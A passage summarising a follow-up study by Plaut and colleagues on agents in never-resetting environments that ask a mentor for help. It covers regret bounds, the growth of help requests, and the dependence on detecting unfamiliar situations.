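The follow-up also covers agents that must earn reward in an environment that never resets. It compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, where each acts in the states its own actions lead to. An agent that traps itself in a bad state therefore loses reward in every later step. Regret and requests for help both grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors, so their averages per step approach zero. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this rate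 is barely sublinear when $n$ is large, and suggest that giving the agent data before it starts could improve it considerably.

Both algorithms need an exact measure of how far a new input is from earlier ones. The follow-up compares this measure to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. If the detector wrongly classifies a new situation as familiar, the agent acts without asking for help when it most needs help.
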